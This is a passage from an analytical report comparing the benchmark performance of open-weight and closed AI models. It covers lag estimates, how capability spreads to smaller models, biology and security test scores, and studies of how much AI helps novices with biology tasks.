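| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Security, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Security index | – | 6 to 7 months |

None of the rows is for biology. The general estimates include some biology questions, but no evaluator in the table reports them separately.

### Different definitions of catching up

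Epoch's method partly explains why it estimates a gap of four months and CAISI estimates eight. For each day of the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tests significance by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random resamples of its benchmark scores and recalculating the index for each one. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples.

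This rule is lenient, since a closed model can come out ahead in 94 resamples out of 100 and still count as matched. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew from four months to six. The lenient rule also tends to make open models with few benchmark results look closer to the frontier, because their scores vary more between resamples, which makes it harder to show that an older closed model was better. For K2.6, Epoch's range of plausible scores runs from 148.4 to 159.3, although its best estimate is only 151.6.

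Epoch and CAISI also measure the lag from different dates. CAISI counts from the release of the closed model that the open one resembles. Epoch's rule, as worded, is to count from the last day the closed frontier was still at that level. For an open model exactly as good as GPT-5, CAISI would count from August 7, 2025, and Epoch could start as late as November 17, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out. This difference could make Epoch's lag more than three months shorter. Epoch's averaging, however, lengthens its lag, because it includes every day that the best open model ages while the closed frontier advances. CAISI and UK AISI measure the lag only once, at the open model's release.

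Epoch's figures can also support a longer lag. The best closed models led the best open ones by an average of 8 ECI points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart. OpenAI therefore took about as long to cover an eight-point gap as the lag CAISI reported for V4 Pro, so I don't think the two organisations' headline numbers show a disagreement about how good open models are.

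Using a different evaluator and different tests can easily change the estimated lag by three or four months. Statistical error within one set of tests matters less. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above the level that CAISI considers similar to GPT-5, and the two models are eight and a half months apart, which is roughly 54 points a month. At that rate, the margin CAISI gives for V4 Pro's rating, 28 points either way, equals about half a month.

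### Different tests

In DeepSeek's own published benchmark results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI estimated that the same model was eight months behind closed models. Most of the difference comes from tests that DeepSeek did not report.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
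| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 32% | 46% |

A developer chooses which results to publish and can tune a model to well-known tests. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results and kept the PortBench tasks private. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones, and warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too short for this reason. The use of private benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, since the security challenges in the last row are public.

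The same thing happened with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June, but some of this apparent progress probably comes from a change in the tests. The 15 benchmarks behind the GLM-5.2 rating no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest results against closed models. On the seven tests outside computer security for which CAISI published scores for both models, GLM-5.2 was never more than about two points ahead, and it was behind on two. GLM-5.2's better results in computer security probably explain another part of the apparent progress.

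Open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by more on long tasks than on short ones. The security company Irregular judged GLM-5.2 roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, though less reliable. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often completed the early stages of multi-step challenges but solved none of the challenges in that suite. UK AISI saw GLM-5.2 stall in a similar way on the network exercise, and says the cause may be a lack of security skill or a general difficulty with sustaining a long plan. If the cause is difficulty with long plans, open models should have the same trouble with long computer tasks in biology.

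Some errors make open models look worse than they are. UK AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision, as Z.ai appears to do, and checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. Neither tested what a determined user could achieve by training the models further.

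### Unreleased models and unfinished lags

Every estimate above compares models that outsiders could test. Epoch points out that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a developer has a model for several months before outsiders can use it, open-weight models are further behind than the published lag suggests. Those extra months help someone planning a defence only if the developer shares what it learns during them.

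These lags measure how long ago closed models reached the abilities that open models have now. We don't yet know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, because none has done so. UK AISI observed some of its largest jumps in security ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them.

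Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On the 32-step network exercise, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the exercise in one of its ten attempts. Only closed models had done so before in these tests, and the best of them finished in six or seven attempts out of ten.

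Three months after the April jump, the leading open model was clearly better than its predecessor but still far from the frontier. If open models take longer than four months to match the April models, the four-month lag measured on the spring models will have been a poor forecast. UK AISI and CAISI had run only a small set of tests on K3, none in biology.

### How a saturated test hides a gap

On GPQA Diamond, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, with standard errors of about 1 point. Calculating GLM-5.2's lag from GPQA Diamond alone would give about two months at most, despite the large gap on ExploitBench.

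(CAISI's 21.4% for GLM-5.2 differs from the 24% in the later joint assessment of K3, although both are for the same benchmark. A gap of 36 points survives a discrepancy of that size, but a gap of 3 points would not.)

The two tests measure different skills, so the comparison doesn't prove that GPQA Diamond hides an equally large gap in science. GLM-5.2 may be closer to Mythos Preview in science than in computer security. FrontierScience is a better check, because it covers physics, chemistry and biology, and strong models score further below its maximum. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on it and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. The 8.5-point difference is about twice its standard error, so a real gap is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

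CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking had produced a similar result half a year earlier, in November 2025. The open-weight model, which came out three months after GPT-5, nearly matched it on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, scoring 89.3% to GPT-5's 89.8%. It was well behind on Cybench, a set of security challenges, scoring 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%.

The ranking of the open models also changed with the test. OpenAI's gpt-oss beat K2 Thinking on Cybench, with 49.5%, but scored 12.6 points lower than K2 Thinking on GPQA. The leading open-weight model in one field can trail in another, so an estimate of the lag in biology has to use the open model that is best at biology, which may not be the one at the top of a general index.

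### What is known about biology

The most direct claim about biology is that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on security and biology tasks. The safety non-profit SaferAI found this, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relied on a TechCrunch report. The article doesn't name any biology test or give scores.

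"A few months behind" could mean a lag of about two months or about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both came out in April 2026, about two months before GLM-5.2, so the lag would be two months if GLM-5.2 had matched them. It would be about five months if GLM-5.2 was only as good as closed models from a few months before those two. The longer lag fits the wording better, and it also fits CAISI's figure of six months for general ability. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Opus 4.7 refused so many of the security tasks that SaferAI could not finish that benchmark with it.

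SecureBio's tests provide firmer evidence, though for an earlier date. In April 2026, SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading closed and open-weight models. GPT-5.5 scored a record 52.0% on VCT, higher than every open-weight model in the comparison. On WCB, the test of rare expert knowledge, only three models scored above GPT-5.5's 53.2% after correction for refusals. All three were closed OpenAI models, and the oldest, GPT-5.2, scored 56.2%.

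GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 2025, and SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 until April 9, 2026, almost four months later. No open-weight model in SecureBio's comparison had matched GPT-5.2 on WCB by then, so the lag on this test was at least that long and still growing.

This minimum lag is uncertain because GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the WCB questions. If it would have failed all of them, its true score is about 47%, and an open-weight model with 50% could already have caught up. The comparison also predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Still, one evaluator measured the lag on biology questions, and the result is consistent with the general estimates of four to eight months. It doesn't support the idea that open models catch up faster in expert biology than in other areas.

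The biology section of CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 records whether models answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed false answer would score as high as a detailed correct one. GLM-5.2 scored higher than American models, which shows that it was more willing to answer, but not how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology capability.

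The lag probably differs between kinds of biology task. On the science questions in CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model less than three months older, although V4 Pro was much weaker overall. That suggests a short lag for textbook biology, though benchmark saturation may be hiding part of it. For long computer tasks, such as designing a set of DNA fragments with specialised software, the security results suggest a longer lag, because open models fall further behind when they must follow a plan over many steps. This is an inference from another field, and UK AISI says of its own security results that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn".

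More recent open models have now taken some of the same biology tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam with twelve open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on tests that include WCB and two of the three ABC-Bench tasks. Each model ran each automated benchmark three times at its highest reasoning setting, and a separate model identified refusals, whether or not the answers were correct. Testing every model the same way removes several of the problems that make scores from different evaluators hard to compare.

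The Beam comparison ranks open models in biology, but it includes no closed models, so it can't show how long after closed models they reached the same level. Borrowing SecureBio's closed-model scores would be risky, because the WCB answers in the Beam comparison were graded by a jury of three open models, all of which were also being tested. A stricter or more generous jury could shift every score by several points, as much as the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on this test. Running GPT-5.2 and one or two other closed models with known release dates through the same tests, with the same jury, would be enough to calculate a lag for biology.

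## How capability reaches smaller models

After an open-weight model matches an earlier closed one, there is usually a further delay before anyone publishes a similarly capable model that runs on a personal computer. The length of the delay depends on the task. Small models have caught up quickly on science exams and mathematics, but they seem to acquire rare facts more slowly, and much expert biology consists of rare facts.

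### The smallest model at a fixed score

To follow capability down to smaller models, an evaluator can fix a test and a score, and then record the smallest open-weight model that has reached that score at each date. The numbers in this example are fictional, for a test on which the chosen score is 50%:

| Date | New model | Score | Smallest open model at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Closed model | 50% | None |
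| June 2025 | Open model, 480 billion parameters | 52% | 480 billion |
| October 2025 | Open model, 600 billion parameters | 65% | 480 billion |
| January 2026 | Open model, 120 billion parameters | 51% | 120 billion |
| August 2026 | Open model, 30 billion parameters | 50% | 30 billion |

The values in the last column can only fall or stay level, since nobody can recall a published model. The October release is the best open model in the table, but it doesn't change the last column because it is larger than the June release.

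In this example, the closed-to-open lag is five months, from January to June 2025. A card with 32 GB of memory holds at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so the August 2026 model is the first that fits in the personal-computer tier. It arrives 14 months after the first open model, which is the large-to-small lag. Together, the two lags mean the capability takes 19 months to get from a closed service to a personal computer.

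The speed of the decline can be expressed as a halving time:

halving time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(starting size ÷ final size)

The drop from 480 billion to 30 billion parameters is a factor of 16, or four halvings in 14 months, which is one every 3.5 months.

Size here means total parameter count. If the column stays level for a stretch, that can mean that no small model was good enough or that nobody tested the small ones. The large-to-small lag is zero if the first open model to reach the score is already small.

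### How fast the size has fallen

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. That gap combines the lag from closed to open models with the lag from large to small ones. Epoch measured the first lag at three months over roughly the same years, which would leave about three to nine months for the second. This split is rough because the two figures come from different tests.

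Epoch published the scores behind its finding, and they can be used to calculate the lag at separate levels of the science test GPQA Diamond:

| Score reached | First closed model | First open model for one gaming card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | Llama 3 8B, April 2024 | 10 months |
| 40% | GPT-4 Preview, November 2023 | Qwen2.5 32B, September 2024 | 10 months |
| 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 5 months |
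| 60% | o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, January 2025 | 4 months |
| 70% | o1, December 2024 | EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 | 7 months |

The data end in August 2025. By then closed models had passed 80%, and no model for a gaming card had.

After a score had reached this tier, the minimum size needed to achieve it kept falling. The first model in the table to score above 60% had 33 billion parameters. In March 2025 a Korean model with 7.8 billion reached 62.6%, and in August a Chinese model with 4.2 billion reached 61.1%. The minimum size fell eightfold in a little over six months, halving about every two months. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights shrank from 16.5 GB to about 2 GB.

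Han, Liu and Sun (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, looked for a general rule behind declines like this one. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where the effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model would need to perform equally well. A model of 10 billion parameters that performs like a reference model of 20 billion has a density of 2. Han and colleagues scored open base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) on five benchmarks. The highest density at each date grew exponentially:

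maximum density ∝ e^(0.007 × days)

The density doubles about every 99 days, or 3.3 months, because 0.007 × 99 is about 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Over a year, the model size needed for a given performance should fall about twelvefold.

By this rule, a 64-billion-parameter model would match DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, in the summer of 2027. That is a 25-fold reduction, or 4.6 halvings at 3.3 months each. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman said he expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one 32 GB card in late 2027, and called that estimate conservative. Both dates are extrapolations, and Han and colleagues note that their rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model.

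A wait of 15 months for small models to reach V4-Pro's level, on top of V4-Pro's own lag behind closed models, is much longer than the 6 to 12 months Epoch measured. Epoch's data cover the months when developers first taught models to reason at length before answering. That training raised exam scores sharply and spread to small models almost at once, so I suspect part of the speed of 2025 came from a one-time gain.

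Researchers have also tracked the computation and money needed for a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Epoch AI has since put the decline at about sixfold a year, a halving every 4.6 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Neither measure can replace the size curve, because a developer can use extra computation to train a small model for longer, and prices also fall when chips improve or companies compete.

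### What makes a small model better

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on worked solutions written by R1, DeepSeek's own much larger model. In Epoch's data, the ordinary assistant version of Qwen2.5 32B scores 47% on GPQA Diamond and the distilled version scores 62%. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on broad knowledge, the score rose only from 70% to 74%. Worked solutions show the smaller model how to break a problem into steps, but they contain only the facts that the larger model used in them.

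Distillation can transfer errors as well. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared the wrong answers that different models gave to obscure factual questions. Models from unrelated developers almost never made up the same wrong answer. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was an exception. In pairings with GPT-4o and with models from three other companies, it gave the same wrong answer 36% to 50% of the time when both models were wrong. Li considers this consistent with heavy training on other models' outputs.

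Better and longer training can improve a model without a teacher model or an increase in size. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, released about nine months apart, both have a 27-billion-parameter version. Gemma 3's version scored 43% on GPQA Diamond and 67% on MMLU-Pro, up from 36% and 57% for Gemma 2's. Unlike distillation on worked solutions, this kind of training can add many facts, because the model trains on more text. The developer pays for the extra computation, and people who download the model benefit for free.

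In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts many problems with known answers, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A 24-billion-parameter model that Mistral released in March 2025 scored 45% on GPQA Diamond. Magistral Small, a reasoning model of the same size released in June, scored 64%. Such training needs a quick and reliable way to check answers. Software can check a calculation or a program in seconds, but checking a proposed experiment may take weeks in a laboratory. This training should therefore help more with calculation and sequence design than with practical troubleshooting.

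A small model can also use more computation when it answers, by writing out a long chain of reasoning. Li compared 30 models with and without such reasoning on factual questions. The average gain was only 2.3 points, and there was no gain on the most obscure questions. But V4-Pro improved by 17 points overall, and its score on the second most obscure group rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. Reasoning can't add new facts to the weights, so it presumably helped the model recall facts it already had, or guess better.

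Computation can also be used to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried this with gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using questions about practical biology and troubleshooting, and scores did not rise. Repeated attempts usually don't help when a model lacks the knowledge a question requires.

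Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, adds no ability, but without it the strongest models in Epoch's consumer group would not fit on a 32 GB graphics card. Li cites work that lists compression after training as one reason models lose rare facts. Published scores usually come from the uncompressed model, so a home user's copy may do slightly worse.

### Facts take up parameters

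Once a model has learned how to solve a type of equation, it can solve any number of them, but it has to memorize facts such as the year a particular museum opened, because they can't be worked out from general principles. Even if the model can narrow the date to a 500-year period, it needs about 9 bits of information to specify the year (2⁹ is 512). According to the studies Li cites, language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-20b could store about 5 GB of facts and gpt-oss-120b about 29 GB.

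To test whether this limit shows up in practice, Li asked models 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from well-known facts to the research topics of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose about 16 points with each tenfold increase in size. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted the score much better than the active parameter count. A developer can therefore reduce the computation per token without losing stored facts, but reducing the memory a model needs is harder.

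The more important test was whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. In that analysis, a tenfold increase in size was worth 15 points, so one doubling was worth about 4.5 points. If the density of knowledge doubled every 3.5 months (a later estimate of the densing law), models of a fixed size should gain about 1.3 points a month. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Li ran the same analysis on developers' published scores for other tests:

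| Test | Open models | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU (an older, easier version) | 30 | 0.58 points |
| Li's obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |

At 1.99 points a month, the GPQA Diamond score of a model of fixed size rises about 24 points in a year, while its knowledge of obscure facts hardly changes. Even at 0.33 points a month, the top of the 95% confidence interval for Li's own questions, the size needed for a given score would fall less than twofold in a year, compared with about elevenfold under the densing law.

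The way Li chose the questions weakens this result somewhat. He assigned their difficulty using six models of increasing size, and dropped about 15% of the questions because a smaller model had answered correctly where a larger one had failed. This favours questions on which size matters, so the close relationship between size and score is partly due to the selection. The selection explains the lack of progress over time less well, and the same pattern appears on SimpleQA, which Li did not write, though only for ten models. The preprint has a single author, who works at a company, and its questions cover people, places and institutions far more than biology.

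If biology follows the same pattern, small models should gain the ability to reason about a described experiment roughly as fast as they gain mathematical ability, but take much longer to learn rare specialist facts. The effect of model size also depended on how obscure the facts were. A tenfold increase in size added 7 points on the most common facts and 28 to 30 points on facts of middling obscurity. It added 8 points on the second most obscure group, since most open models of any size knew few of those facts. A large and a small model should therefore score about the same on textbook biology and differ most on moderately specialised knowledge.

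Based on Li's average figures, going from 1.6 trillion to 64 billion parameters would lower the score on a purely factual test by about 22 points, and later small models would recover little of that loss. A real biology test also requires reasoning, so the loss should be smaller. OpenAI's two open models are consistent with this, since they score nearly the same in mathematics but differ more on knowledge-heavy tests.

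However, capacity limits how much a model can store across all subjects combined. An 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 2 GB of facts at 2 bits per parameter, and the text of a long biology textbook takes up only a few megabytes. A general-purpose model divides its capacity among history, geography, films and everything else in its training data. Li's results explain why small general-purpose models lack rare facts, but they don't rule out a small specialised model that stores a great deal of biology.

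Models are also more likely to recall facts that appear often in their training text. For the best-known places and institutions in Li's set, models gave the correct name 73% of the time but the correct founding year only 47% of the time. Many pages mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Similarly, a model may describe a common laboratory method well but miss an unusual way it fails, which a few specialists have seen and hardly anyone has written down. A larger model can store more of its training text, but it can't learn facts missing from that text.

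OpenAI's experience suggests that the amount of biology text in the training data matters less for scores on current tests. The company roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b scored about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model that was trained on the full amount and performed similarly on general benchmarks. Half of a large collection may still repeat common facts often enough for a model to learn them. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison wasn't a controlled experiment.

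### How far search makes up the difference

A small model with web access can look up facts it hasn't memorized, such as a founding year or the recommended temperature for a routine reaction. If missing facts were the only difference between small and large models, good search should remove most of that difference.

OpenAI had found in earlier work that search raises biology scores, so Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to browse the web while answering biology questions. The model became very good at answering written biology questions, but it still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Since it had both search and extra training on that task, missing facts were probably not the main obstacle.

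Some of the knowledge that small models lack is also hard to find online. Search should help a small model more with the everyday methods in MBCT than with the rare expert knowledge in WCB or the VCT questions, which SecureBio had screened against web searches.

The model also has to search well. *AgentFloor* (2026) tested 17 models on tool-use tasks at six levels of difficulty. Most open models between 3 and 26 billion parameters were reliable on the simplest tasks. Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 did about as well as GPT-5, by then nine months old, at most levels, but GPT-5 did better at the hardest level, where tasks require many steps. Looking up one fact is a short task, but small models are still weak at longer ones, such as finding several papers, noticing that they disagree and deciding which applies to a particular experiment.

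*AgentFloor* also shows how easily a test can underestimate a small model. On one of the hardest tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral worked through the steps correctly but failed all five attempts because it never submitted its answer through the required tool. When an instruction to submit was added, it succeeded all five times. GPT-5 and several other models still failed every attempt with the same instruction.

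Web search also reduces the privacy of running a model at home, since the queries go to an outside company.

### Contamination and narrow tuning

Small models' benchmark scores may improve more than their abilities do, for two reasons. One is contamination, where the training data includes test questions or close copies of them, so the model can remember the answers. The other is narrow tuning, where a model is trained on the kinds of question a benchmark contains, which improves its score more than its performance elsewhere. Epoch warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the real lag behind closed models may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months.

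WMDP and the biology part of GPQA are public, so a developer could easily train on them and report scores on the same questions. That developer would appear to have made a far better biology model. Wallace and colleagues included both benchmarks in the training data for their worst-case version of gpt-oss-120b, and then judged the model on other tests.

Epoch's data contain some signs of narrow gains. The 4.2-billion-parameter model that matched DeepSeek's distilled 33-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, against 74% for the larger model. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 15 billion parameters, beat Gemma 3 27B by more than 14 points on GPQA Diamond but trailed it by about 100 points on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Neither comparison is conclusive, because Epoch's table combines scores from different sources and LMArena votes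 partly reflect style.

A stricter version of the size curve requires a model to score at least 60% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model met both thresholds in January 2025, followed by a 15-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in April and an 8.2-billion-parameter model in May. No smaller model in the table had met them by August. Over those months, the minimum size fell fourfold under the stricter rule, compared with eightfold on GPQA Diamond alone. This suggests that narrow tuning accounts for a good part of the apparent decline, but probably not all of it.

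Contamination may also explain the rise in GPQA scores that Li found at a fixed model size. GPQA's questions have been public since 2023, so newer models have had more chances to train on them. But SimpleQA is also public, and models of a fixed size have hardly improved on it, even though its short, factual answers are easy to memorise and should make it one of the easiest tests to inflate. This suggests that contamination isn't the whole explanation, but how much it contributes is still unclear, because ten models is a small sample and developers may have had less interest in SimpleQA.

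### Biology scores by model size

No public series appears to track dual-use biology scores by model size over time. SecureBio's *Trends in Biology* dashboard comes closest. According to SecureBio, it covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures, with every model run in the same configuration. It includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines the results using the same method as Epoch's general index. But SecureBio says the dashboard is about frontier models, and doesn't mention a breakdown by size in its announcement.

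Model families released in several sizes should provide the next best evidence, since the models in a family usually share much of their training. Wallace and colleagues chose the larger gpt-oss model because it was more capable. That makes sense for estimating the worst case, but it leaves no matching biology scores for gpt-oss-20b, the one that runs on a personal computer. Comparable biology scores are also hard to find for different sizes of Gemma, or for DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro.

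Qwen2.5 provides one usable pair. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) gives WMDP scores for two sizes of the model, tested in the same way:

| Part of WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 75% | 81% | 6 points |
| Chemistry | 50% | 61% | 11 points |
| Computer security | 53% | 61% | 8 points |

The larger model has more than four times as many parameters as the smaller one, and its lead is smallest in biology, partly because the biology scores are already high and leave less room to improve. Its odds of answering correctly are 1.4 times the smaller model's in biology, 1.6 times in chemistry and 1.4 times in computer security. On these questions, biology scores don't depend more on model size than scores in the other two subjects do, although they would be expected to if the questions tested rare facts.

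Scores from other evaluators are similar. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.6% on the biology part and Qwen3-8B scored 78.6%, both above human experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 86.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, each plus or minus about 2 points. If the two reports' test methods are comparable, Qwen3-8B, which fits easily on a laptop, scores about 8 points below gpt-oss-120b, which has 14 times as many parameters.

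These small differences are weak evidence about expert biology, because WMDP is too easy. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its researchers also had three language models guess from the answer choices alone, and set aside the questions that could be answered this way, which left 868 of the 1,273. A small model can therefore do well on WMDP partly through clues in the wording, and recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it. The scores do show that the textbook-level knowledge in WMDP had reached the personal-computer tier by 2025.

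Two models of the same size can score similarly on one biology test and far apart on another. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B were only 7 points apart on WMDP, but on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Llama scored 48.0% and Qwen scored 84.7%. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to what a small model can do in biology, and a release decision based on size without testing could miss a large difference.

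SecureBio's tests could fill this gap if someone regularly ran small open models on them. GPT-5.5's April 2026 scores on MBCT and WCB would make good fixed thresholds. Both tests use only text, so weak image reading would not lower small models' scores. If storage for rare facts limits small models, one that fits on a personal computer should match GPT-5.5's score on everyday methods well before it matches the score on rare expert knowledge.

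## From test scores to laboratory work

When an open-weight model that runs on a personal computer matches a biology score that only closed frontier models had reached before, its users can get equally good answers to questions like those in the test. They still may not be able to do more biology, because a novice also has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and carry out laboratory instructions by hand. In two studies published in 2026, novices had access to closed models from mid-2025, for computer tasks in one study and laboratory work in the other. AI made a large difference on the computer tasks, but any benefit in the laboratory was too small for the study to detect reliably.

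### The evidence before 2026

Early studies tested whether chatbots help people write plans for a biological attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review led by researchers at the AI company Cohere, examined four of them. One had no comparison group that used only the internet. In a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100, people who used AI did not score significantly better than people who had only the internet. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not give enough detail for outsiders to judge the result.

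Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. They recommended studying every step toward a biological attack, including access to materials, specialist skills and laboratories, because getting information is only an early step. Their criticism of the studies' methods weakens their own conclusion, since a small study can easily miss a moderate effect. The newest models named in the four studies were GPT-4 and Claude 3, which were much weaker than the models of mid-2025.

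In June 2025, Epoch AI examined how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch argued that a low score on such a benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is inconclusive, because the benchmarks don't test manual skill or access to a laboratory.

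The companies' own trials with people were hard to interpret. In one Anthropic trial, the internet-only group scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score. Epoch pointed out that this would be 125%, and that Anthropic had not published the range of the scale. Epoch found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk, and the last three are major developers of open-weight models. Epoch still thought Anthropic was right to add precautions to Claude Opus 4, because the existing tests could not rule the risk out. It said answering the sceptics would probably require trials in a real laboratory.

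### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, including VCT, HPCT, MBCT, WCB and ABC-Bench. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the web. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the long coding and agent tasks. Most did a single task, either with or without AI. The AI users could consult several models at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4.

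AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after statistical adjustment. The paper's abstract describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the claim. But 4.16 is an odds ratio: AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four, while accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the effect is large on either measure.

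| Test | Novices, web only | Novices with AI | Experts, web only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| MBCT | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. However, the novices had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues or AI. The result therefore does not show that the novices had become experts.

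The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On MBCT, a novice who copied a good model's answers would have scored about 49%, nearly twice the average for novices with AI. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices with AI beat every model on one general test, Humanity's Last Exam, but a few participants had found the questions online, so this exception is weak evidence that human judgment added anything.

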